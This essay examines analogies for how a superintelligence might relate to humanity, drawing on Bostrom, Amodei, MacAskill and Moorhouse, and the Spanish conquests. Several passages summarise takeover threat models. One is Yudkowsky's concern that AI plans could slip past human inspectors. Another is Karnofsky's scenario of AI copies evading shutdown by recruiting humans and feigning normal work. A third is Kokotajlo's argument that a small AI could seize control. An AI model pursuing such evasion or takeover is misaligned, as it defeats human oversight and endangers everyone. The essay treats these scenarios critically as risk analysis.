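# Historical and animal analogies for superintelligence and humanity, and what each assumes

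## What the analogies compare and how they carry assumptions

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has lived alongside one, so people usually imagine its relationship to humanity by starting from a familiar one. Three comparisons are common. The first is between a modern industrial society and a medieval one. The medieval society would lose any war, but its people can learn, bargain and perhaps eventually catch up. The second compares humanity to dogs, as Samuel Butler, later a novelist, did in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. It suggests a future of dependence, whose comfort or misery is up to the owner. The third compares humanity to ants, which people often destroy, usually without hating them, because the ants live where somebody wants to build.

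All three analogies involve a power asymmetry, the degree to which one party can decide what happens to another that cannot resist, leave or retaliate. They differ in how complete the asymmetry is and in what the stronger party does with its power. A medieval king facing a modern army still has envoys, hostages and difficult terrain, while an ant colony has nothing comparable. Anyone who picks one of the three therefore takes a position on several factual questions about AI, often without noticing.

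### Three forms of superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. He left open what it would run on and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

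In the same paper Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, which has about seven years left as of October 2026. The strongest AI systems now outdo specialists at some intellectual tasks but still depend on human direction in others. Researchers do not agree that any of them is a superintelligence.

Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, summarizes the speed form as one that does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's example, in which a mind running a million times faster than a brain gets through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A thousand years is about 8.8 million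 hours, and a millionth of that is just under nine hours.

The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the term, roughly, as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Such a system improves when somebody adds members or organises them better. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains "qualitatively" to mean that such a mind could carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, even if it were no better or faster at the tasks humans can do. Bostrom explains the idea by pointing to the difference between humans and other animals.

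The comparison between medieval and modern society illustrates speed and collective superintelligence. As far as anyone knows, modern people are not born with better brains than medieval people, but there are more of them, they are better organised, and they inherit several more centuries of other people's work. A fast enough mind could do those centuries of thinking by itself, since a mind a million times faster than a human's would get through seven hundred years' worth in about six hours. But a good part of those centuries went into things that faster thinking can't speed up, such as crop trials, which take a season.

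Having more minds may also help less than it seems. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* points out that Europe in 1700 produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people and a tiny fraction of today's intellectuals, and that today's much larger scientific world has not produced proportionally more Newtons. Another replies that earlier scientists took the easier discoveries. The commenters do not settle the question, and one says that most of the evidence offered is anecdotal.

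Some analogies use a modern society as the stronger party, but that is the kind of entity Bostrom excluded from his definition of superintelligence in 1998. A modern society has factions that disagree, and a weaker people can sometimes play one against another. If a superintelligence turned out to be a single agent with one set of aims, humans would not have that option, and anyone relying on the comparison could miss this.

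Analogies with dogs and ants illustrate quality superintelligence. An unsigned *FAQ* on the subject argues that speeding up a dog's brain, however much, would not produce the equivalent of a human one. But it reports only that "some people think" an intellect could stand in the same relation to human brains as human brains do to those of dogs. That caution is right, because dogs show that gaps of this sort exist below humans but not whether there is room for another above them.

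Bostrom distinguishes the tasks that each form of superintelligence can do directly from those it can do indirectly. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually produce the others. On that view, a superintelligence that starts out like the modern society in the first comparison could later build something closer to the human in the other two.

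### The form of an argument by analogy

An analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with an unfamiliar one, the target. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. Someone who compares humans to ants, for example, means that a machine would relate to humans as a builder relates to ants. People match the parts of the source and target, then apply what they know about the source to the target.

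They do this for two purposes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* treats as related but distinguishable. One is discovery, where an analogy only has to suggest something worth looking into. The other is justification, where somebody offers the analogy as a reason to believe a conclusion, and here more has to go right. The argument runs:

1. The source has feature B.
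2. In the source, B leads to C.
3. The target resembles the source.
4. So C holds for the target.

Most of the trouble is in the third line. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, most of which have nothing to do with C. The argument works only if the target shares B and the background conditions B needs to produce C in the source. If any of these is missing, the conclusion does not follow, however similar the two are otherwise.

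"We build over ant hills" fits the form above. In the physicist Stephen Hawking's version, reprinted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018), the person in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants but floods a region that contains an anthill. B is the builders' enormous advantage in intelligence, and C is the death of the ants. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over humans, so humans can expect the same treatment.

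But what actually kills the ants? Several things have to be true together:

- The project needs the ground they live on.
- The ants cannot stop it.
- Sparing them would cost something, such as a delay or a different site.
- The builders give the ants' survival less weight than that cost.
- The ants have nothing to offer or threaten that would change the builders' minds.

The gap in intelligence explains the second condition and much of the last, but not the fourth. Suppose the project manager keeps beehives in the same valley. Bees are no better than ants at resisting a dam, and the gap in intelligence is about as large, yet she moves the hives before the water rises because she wants the honey or is fond of the bees. The gap alone therefore cannot explain what happens to the ants.

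Hawking himself supplies the missing condition. His warning applies if a superintelligent AI's goals "aren't aligned with ours", where alignment means that an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. With that condition, the anthill analogy illustrates a narrower point well: a very capable agent can destroy weaker creatures without malice, through ordinary competence at something else. The analogy gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. That conclusion requires evidence about how engineers build AI systems and what aims those systems end up with.

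### Seven questions for any analogy

The anthill argument depended on an unstated assumption about the builders' motives. Other analogies depend on unstated assumptions about other things, and the following questions are meant to find them. Each question should be asked about both the source and the target of the analogy. Where the answers differ, the next question is whether the conclusion depended on that point.

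1. Is the gap one of degree or of kind? In a gap of degree, the weaker party could close the difference, or at least follow what the stronger party does, given enough time, teaching or tools. In a gap of kind, no amount of these would be enough. A medieval mason's child, brought up in a modern city, could become a structural engineer. A dog could not, whoever taught it.

2. Can the weaker side understand what the stronger side is doing? This is easy to run together with the size of the gap, but people often follow or check things they could never have devised. Most readers of a mathematical proof are in that position.

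3. Can the two communicate? Societies can exchange envoys, and a dog and its owner manage a limited traffic of commands and moods. Ants and engineers have no channel at all. A shared language is not purely a protection, though. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, lists persuading and manipulating among the things a superintelligence would be extremely good at.

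4. Does the stronger side need anything from the weaker? Labour, knowledge and company would all count. Needing something that the weaker side merely occupies is a different matter, and a worse one for the weaker side: the dam needs the valley and has no use for the ants.

5. Why would it care? Affection, law, religion and fear of reprisal have all restrained strong parties at one time or another. Whoever relies on one of these has to explain how a machine would come to have it.

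6. Who shaped whom? People bred dogs to suit people. Gorillas had no hand in making humans what they are. With AI the party that expects to become the weaker one is doing the designing, and Bostrom, who compares humanity's prospects under a superintelligence to the position of gorillas under humans, names this as the one advantage humans have: they make the first move.

7. How fast did the gap open? Medieval Europe became modern over several centuries, and the lineages that led to humans and to ants separated hundreds of millions of years ago. The essay on Edge describes a machine reaching radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours, though it also allows for a gradual transition with many parties involved. The pace matters because learning, negotiating and arming all take the weaker side time.

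### Why the choice of analogy matters

People already rely a good deal on comparisons when they think about AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from a nationally representative sample of more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. The study used metaphors because people often struggle to describe their perceptions of such a complicated technology directly.

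Lawmakers and judges use analogies for AI too. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), by Matthijs Maas, surveys 55 of them and sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Maas describes how analogies influence what engineers build, what scholars study, which issues reach the regulatory agenda, how legislators frame a problem, and how courts decide cases. For over a decade, for instance, the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. That framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison leads to a different view of whether the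 weapons are lawful.

A metaphor can shift opinion at the margin without deciding it. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. Most of the virus group still favoured law and order, but the majority was smaller than in the beast group.

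The three comparisons for superintelligence could lead to very different policies. Someone thinking of ants will probably want to prevent the machine from being built, since nothing an ant does affects the dam. Someone thinking of dogs has reason to shape the machine's attachments while people still can. Someone using the medieval comparison would focus on treaties, trade and institutions that both sides would have an interest in keeping. A government could pursue more than one of these approaches, but they require different people and different laws, and preventing the machine from being built conflicts with the other two.

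In the "animal" entry of Maas's survey, the AI is the animal. It can act on its own to some extent but falls short of full human competence, and the policy questions are whether it deserves protection from abuse and who is responsible for the damage it does. None of the 55 entries casts humans as the animal. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* notes that the entries also carry conflicting assumptions: calling AI a "black box" implies that nobody can see how it works, whereas calling it an "organism" implies that patient study would reveal this.

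Maas recommends asking which features a metaphor highlights and which it obscures, rather than picking a correct one. He holds that in some sense an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. Others are less tolerant. Matthew Barnett, for example, argues against most of the analogies used for AI risk. Maas's view is reasonable for someone choosing how to frame a statute, but it fits less well when people use an analogy to make a prediction, such as "humanity will fare as ants do", because a prediction can be wrong.

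## A modern society and a medieval one

Anyone would expect a present-day industrial country to quickly win a war against the whole of Europe as it was in 1300, even though the soldiers on both sides would have the same brains. This analogy therefore assumes the least of the three. It does not require that any mind can be better in kind than a human one, only that knowledge, numbers, energy and organisation can make one side overwhelmingly stronger than another that is just as clever.

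The historian Ian Morris tried to measure such advantages in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). He scores societies on four traits: energy capture, organisation (measured by the size of the largest city), information technology and the capacity to make war. On each trait, he gives the leading region in the year 2000 a score of 250 and scales all other scores to it. Energy capture includes food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. Morris puts it at roughly 26,000 kilocalories per person per day in the late medieval West, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000, so a modern Westerner uses nearly nine times as much energy as a medieval one.

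The war-making scores differ much more. The West scores 250 points in 2000, 5 in 1900 and half a point in 1800, and the medieval West scores lower still. The modern West therefore uses nine times as much energy per head as the medieval West, but its war-making score is more than five hundred times as high.

Both series are rough. Medieval governments kept no energy statistics, so Morris works from scattered evidence and from better-documented societies at a similar level. Military strength is even harder to measure because horse archers and aircraft carriers have no natural common unit, and the fiftyfold step between 1900 and 2000 is his own judgement. Even if he is wrong by a factor of five, the modern side would still be a hundred times stronger.

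### An air conditioner in the Middle Ages

Knowledge is the least visible of these advantages. Its best-known illustration is the air conditioner, an example used for years by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence. Somebody in the tenth century who was asked how people might cool a house a thousand years later would give sensible answers, such as building it somewhere cooler or running a stream through it. Even a very clever person would not have suggested an air conditioner, because nobody then knew how pressure and temperature are related. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the gas release that heat outdoors, and then lets it expand, which makes it cold.

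A good medieval smith given the blueprint for an air conditioner might follow every pipe and joint and still have no reason to expect cold air to come out, because he lacks a fact about gases that the drawing doesn't contain.

This matters most to anyone who hopes to keep a powerful AI system safe by reading its plans before approving them. If a plan relies on a regularity the inspector doesn't know about, she can understand each step and still not see what the whole plan will do. Yudkowsky suspects that the human mind is likely to have such unknown regularities. People discovered optical illusions and hypnosis without predicting either from a theory of the brain, and there may be other effects that nobody has found. On his view, an AI system might get past its human guards by a method they would not have recognised even if they had read it in a plan.

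How far the analogy holds depends on the field. No amount of intelligence will beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and chemists know enough to say that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold. Some questions in physics look similarly settled. If faster-than-light travel were possible, for example, it would be even harder to explain why no other civilisation seems to have reached us. But some people in the tenth century also thought they understood how the world worked, and it would be a little surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the laws of nature.

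The smith's ignorance is also easy to correct. Somebody could explain how the gas works, or build the machine and let him put his hand in front of it. The second method works only when people can safely try a thing before they depend on it, which is true of an air conditioner but less true of a plan that can be tried only once.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used a medieval figure to reassure people. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who looks at modern jobs and decides they are fake, a way for people with plenty to eat to pass the time. Altman hopes we would think the same of jobs in the far future. Like Yudkowsky's smith, the farmer lacks the knowledge of a later society. But the farmer's descendants inherited everything invented after him, whereas Yudkowsky is thinking of an opponent who keeps the knowledge to itself. Altman's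 analogy is therefore reassuring only if humans inherit what is invented in the future.

### A country of geniuses

The most widely repeated picture of AI as a society comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. It describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of copies of one AI model. The model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies could work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

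This country combines speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence, with some extra talent per head. Amodei rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, because progress depends on more than intelligence. Cells grow at their own rate. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so a cleverer physicist could help mostly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits slow change, and physical limits can't be changed. Amodei borrows a term from economics and asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when everything else stays the same.

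He thinks the gain would be large in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. His best evidence is that some discoveries came long after they were possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If many such discoveries are already possible, one society could get far ahead of another without any new data, by noticing them first.

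Fifteen months later Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), gave the country a population and turned to the dangers. He asks the reader to play the national security adviser of a major state in about 2027, when 50 million people appear somewhere in the world, each far more capable than any living statesman or scientist, and take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. The adviser has five things to worry about:

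- whether the country is hostile and could dominate the world by force or influence;
- whether, if it simply follows instructions, terrorists could hire it;
- whether a dictator or a company built it in order to seize power;
- whether it would wreck other economies merely by competing with them peacefully;
- whether the sheer pace of change would destabilise everyone else.

Fortune (2026) read the essay as a call for American policymakers and the industry to wake up. The image is a good way to get officials' attention, since they already have procedures for dealing with a powerful new state. But those procedures assume that a state has a territory, a government that can sign a treaty, and citizens who want to go on living. Fifty million copies of one model might have none of these, and a flaw in one copy could be present in all of them. Amodei himself says the analogy is imperfect, because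 the geniuses' motives could lie anywhere between complete obedience and something quite alien. This leaves a large question open, because three of the adviser's five worries depend on whose purposes the country serves, which can't be inferred from its population and speed.

### How quickly a lead of centuries could open

Modern Europe took hundreds of years to develop from medieval Europe. Applying the analogy to AI requires a reason to think a comparable gap could open within a lifetime, and Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse offer one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

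One thought experiment compresses everything that people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in the middle of 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about two hundred days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a limit of twenty-four hours would have led to a much riskier course.

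If every process sped up equally, history would run faster but come out the same. People don't speed up, however, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second version, in which inventions arrive on their actual dates but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This puts the reader in the medieval position, able to see all the new inventions but without enough time to understand them.

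They base their argument that something like this will happen on growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends they report, the cost of running an AI system at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run such systems grows about two and a half times. Together, these trends increase the number of AI researchers the world could run about twenty-five-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. This growth hardly matters while AI systems contribute little to research, but once their combined effort matches that of human researchers, it accounts for almost all the growth in total research effort.

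Scientific progress grows more slowly than research effort. Easy discoveries are made first, so later ones take more work, and researchers who work on the same problem at the same time make each other less productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard economic growth model and find that making a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade, roughly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches the human total. Over ten years it grows about ten-million-fold, which in the model yields more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

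The obvious reply is that research requires more than thinking. Experiments take time, drug trials take years, and somebody has to build the laboratories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this by raising the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase in effort, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. It also argues that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while medicine lags, and that AI systems could use their abundant capacity for thought to plan each experiment very carefully. I find the point about planning stronger for physics and chemistry than for research that has to wait for patients to age.

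The argument also starts from when AI systems contribute as much research effort as all humans combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will probably happen within two decades.

Roughly 600 years separate the late Middle Ages from today. At ten times the original pace, technology would make the same progress in 60 years, and at a hundred times, in 6. But progress was very uneven over those centuries. On Morris's figures, energy capture rose by less than half between 1400 and 1800, then sixfold in the next 200 years. Repeating only those last 200 years of progress would take 20 years at ten times the original pace and 2 years at a hundred times.

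These times measure how long technology takes to advance, but not who gets ahead of whom. If people can buy, use and learn from what AI systems invent, most of them advance too, as the descendants of Altman's farmer did. A gap opens between AI systems and humanity only to the extent that people cannot absorb these inventions or do not control them.

Most evidence on today's pace comes from inside AI research. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was producing much of the code at Anthropic and already substantially speeding up work on the next generation of systems. He thought AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself. He is well placed to know, but he has a company to promote, and he gives no speedup figure to use in the calculation above. Faster coding is also a poor guide to the overall speedup. If programming takes half of a team's time and AI reduces that half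 to nothing, the team works only twice as fast until something shortens the other half.

Test results have a similar weakness. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the best systems matched experts on machine learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours. They add that these problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while working researchers must choose a direction, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result. A tenfold pace across all technology would require much more than either kind of evidence shows.

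### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AI may not need a lead of centuries. His *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes systems that can do only roughly what a person working remotely can do, rather than superintelligence. He argues that there could still be enough of them to defeat humanity.

The estimate depends on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that one copy then needs 10^14 calculations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of personnel in the US armed forces, including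 reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. Using her estimate and changing nothing else would cut the population to about 30 million. He points out that using all of her central assumptions would give a larger population than his, because they also raise the computing power needed for training. Amodei's 50 million is several times smaller than Karnofsky's figure, but the argument doesn't depend on a precise number. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each.

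Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off the computers, but he expects a large population of them to find a way round this. They might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or appear to work normally on a company's machines while doing something else. He suggests picturing a huge and growing number of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, and he sees no reason to be less alarmed by AI systems.

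He also acknowledges that his scenario assumes AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and he leaves the reason for later essays. This assumption matters most for his reply to people who expect rival AI systems to keep each other in check. He says a balance of power doesn't help if the AI systems share goals that humans do not and are willing to work together. If they are not willing, we can't infer much from the total number of copies, just as we can't infer much about who will win a war from the number of people in the world.

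### What medieval people could do that we might not

People from a medieval society could catch up with a modern one by studying at its universities, copying its tools and marrying into it, and their grandchildren might not notice there had been a gap.

Learning takes time, however, and the analogy assumes that the modern society stays the same while the medieval one catches up. Suppose instead that the modern society advances at ten times the normal pace. A student who spends five years learning what her teachers knew when she enrolled will graduate behind them by fifty years of normal progress. Even if humans could in principle follow everything a superintelligence did, which is disputed, the gap might never close in practice. Humans also have no obvious equivalent of moving to a modern country and becoming a citizen, since a person cannot become one of the AI copies in a datacentre.

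The two human societies also want many of the same things. Both need food, warmth and safety for their children, and each can predict fairly reliably what would please or frighten the other. These shared wants can lead to war over farmland as easily as to trade, but they give negotiators a starting point. AI systems need electricity, chips and somewhere to put them. They need land and energy as we do, but they lack the hunger and family feeling that might help them recognise our needs as like their own. We don't yet know whether training could give them a substitute, and we can't learn this from the medieval comparison, because people in both societies have that sympathy by nature.

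### One modern person in 1300

The comparison so far assumes that the modern society arrives with its factories. A single engineer who landed in 1300 might know how an air conditioner works, but she would have no electricity, no motor, no suitable refrigerant and no workshop that could make a compressor that doesn't leak. To get any of these, she would have to persuade local smiths to help her and a local lord not to kill her. Her knowledge might eventually be worth a great deal to them, but for the first few years they would have nearly all the power.

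A new AI system would likewise depend on human industry, because humans run the power stations, make the chips and repair the cooling. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and they expect that humans would have to help build the first sophisticated ones. They therefore think a self-expanding industry of robots building robots would start fairly gradually. During that period, people could refuse, bargain or shut the system down.

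But the engineer has to start from charcoal and horses, while an AI system starts in a world that already has factories, many of them connected to the internet, and it can order parts. Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to his fears, and answers that AI systems could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up the design of new robots, or act through people. Many employees already follow instructions from someone they have never met. The engineer's medieval hosts could also still support themselves if they turned her away, whereas a society that has handed much of its work to AI systems would lose a great deal by switching them off, and would lose more with each further job it handed over.

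## Recorded meetings of unequal societies

No modern state has met a medieval one, so evidence about such a meeting must come from cases with a smaller gap. Writers on AI most often choose the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century, in which a few hundred Europeans at a time took control of places with far larger populations. These conquests came before the industrial revolution, so the Europeans' advantage was much smaller than a modern army's would have been. Whether the conquests support a prediction about AI depends on why the Europeans won, and historians dispute much of the popular account.

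### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. On the way to the capital, Cortés entered Tlaxcala, an independent state that had held off the Aztecs for decades. According to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the Tlaxcalans fought him for about twenty days and then joined him. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés into the capital, where Cortés took him hostage and tried to govern through him.

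In April 1520 some 900 more Spaniards landed on the coast with orders to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. He left a garrison in Tenochtitlan, attacked the newcomers by surprise in late May with fewer than 300 Spaniards and 200 local warriors, and enlisted the survivors. By the time he got back, the city was rising against the garrison. He fought his way out on the night of 30 June, losing at least 800 Spaniards and about 4,000 Tlaxcalans, killed or captured. Smallpox reached the city that autumn. In May 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local troops, and the city surrendered on 13 August after an eleven-week siege.

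Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor and his heir a few years earlier, and two of the emperor's other sons had then fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in Cajamarca on 16 November. Pizarro's men ambushed him, killed at least 2,000 of his attendants, many of them unarmed, and took him alive. The large Inca army outside the town did not counterattack. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, executed him in July 1533, and took the city of Cusco that November with no more than 300 Spaniards and about 40,000 local allies. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536. He besieged Cusco for ten months and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the city.

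Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, had the narrower aim of holding the ports that controlled the region's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder, sometimes more than he did, and no epidemic weakened them. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510 and Malacca, near modern Singapore, in 1511. His attack on Aden in 1513 failed, which left his rivals a route through the Red Sea.

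### How large was the advantage?

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses these three stories to argue that a small AI system could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was answering people who thought an AI system would first need more power than the rest of the world combined. He lists four handicaps that the conquerors overcame:

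- they had a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power;
- their technology and their strategic and diplomatic skill were better than their opponents', but not by much;
- they knew very little about the places they were invading;
- they fought among themselves.

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains the outcome. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He guesses that they would have lacked the cunning that came from experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. Pizarro could copy Cortés, while Atahualpa had apparently heard nothing of what had happened to Moctezuma.

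If so, one well-informed messenger from Mexico might have saved Atahualpa. Atahualpa lacked a fact, as the medieval smith did with the air conditioner, and he could have understood it at once. People today are better off because they can read about every coup and conquest that an AI system has read about, but this helps them only against methods that somebody has already tried.

The weakest part of Kokotajlo's argument is the claim that the technological edge was small. In the Americas, the equipment that mattered most was steel swords, armour and horses, and the local armies had none of them. Most of this equipment was very old, and a Roman army able to cross the Atlantic would have had many of the same advantages fifteen centuries earlier. By that measure, the military gap between the Spaniards and the Aztecs was enormous, even though the Aztecs matched or surpassed the Spaniards at other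 things, such as running a very large city.

Albuquerque's case is a better example of a small overall lead, but he too had a large lead in one decisive area, naval combat. Portuguese warships could beat almost anything else afloat in the Indian Ocean, and a fleet that controls the sea can starve a port or leave whenever a battle goes badly. Comparing average ability would not have revealed this advantage. An AI system that was mediocre at most things could gain a similar advantage if it was far ahead at one skill, such as breaking into computers, and much else depended on that skill.

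### Disease and allies

Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI analogies, objected that European diseases were the main cause of the conquest of the Americas. People there had no immunity to smallpox. Barnett argued that a society that loses most of its population also loses its chain of command and can hardly resist. He pointed out that in Africa, where people did have immunity to these diseases, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

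Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and added the caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories of the period. He replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even if it had cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, the Spaniards would still have faced a vastly larger opponent. He also doubted that the Black Death, which killed on a comparable scale, had let small bands of foreigners take over European kingdoms.

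The timing in Mexico partly supports each of them. As Kokotajlo noted, Cortés had captured the emperor and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived. But he had also lost the capital by then, and he took it only after the epidemic had killed Moctezuma's successor and many of the defenders. The epidemic killed some of his allies too. Since the disease and the large army of allies both preceded the final siege, nobody can tell from this one case whether either would have been enough without the other.

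The allies raise a more serious difficulty, because they made up more than 99% of the attackers at the siege, according to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021). Most were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs, and many had been Aztec subjects. They also made their own decisions. At the end of June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allies then went home and came back in July, when the defenders were retreating. If they had stayed home, Cortés would have had fewer than a thousand men outside a hostile city.

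Kokotajlo treats the Spaniards' allies as evidence for his view, because the Spaniards were so good at recruiting them. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. This scenario is more plausible than a conquest by an army of robots, and it fits the fact that AI systems already advise many people.

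The Tlaxcalans may have recruited Cortés, rather than the other way around. The archaeologist David Carballo told Discover that native peoples were coaching Cortés "all the time". When Cortés passed through the city of Cholula on his way to the capital, its lords were massacred. He later told his king that the massacre was a strike against treachery. A review on Not Even Past, a history website, reports a different account from the historian Matthew Restall, in which the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish Cholula for leaving their alliance and siding with the Aztecs. If that is right, the Tlaxcalans planned some of what looks like Spanish cunning.

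Much of the evidence for Cortés's brilliance comes from his own letters to a king from whom he needed a pardon and hoped for a reward. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) disputes the heroic version of the story, including the ideas that native people took the Spaniards for gods and that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*) complained that Restall sometimes sets up straw men, because few readers today would admit to believing the cruder myths. That criticism is fair but limited. Kokotajlo also rejects the story about gods, but his argument depends on the belief in exceptional cunning, which has lasted better.

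The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons for allying with the Spanish and still ended up under Spanish rule. Carballo explains why in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). A dominant city-state in central Mexico taxed the places it defeated but left their politics and religion largely alone, so the Tlaxcalans expected something similar from their new partners. But Spain was beginning to build an empire that governed directly. The Tlaxcalans had judged the military situation well but misjudged what sort of power they were helping. Anyone who relies on an AI system to defeat a rival could make the same mistake, even if the system were not especially cunning.

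### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo also answers the possible objection that he chose three famous winners. He argues that three such victories within about thirty years, by people from the same corner of Europe, can hardly be a coincidence. He adds that the conquistadors did not have a long list of failures, since they had beaten the two largest empires in the Americas, and that the Portuguese had only one Indian Ocean in which to succeed or fail. He had predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a third case would exist, and he found Albuquerque on the morning he began writing.

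The reply counters the idea that the conquerors were merely lucky, but it is weaker as a claim about how often such attempts succeed, because many failed, including some by the same people. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés surprised in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, four of whom reached Mexico City eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, took about 600 men into what is now the southeastern United States in 1539. He died there, and roughly half of his men got out. In 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Guangzhou.

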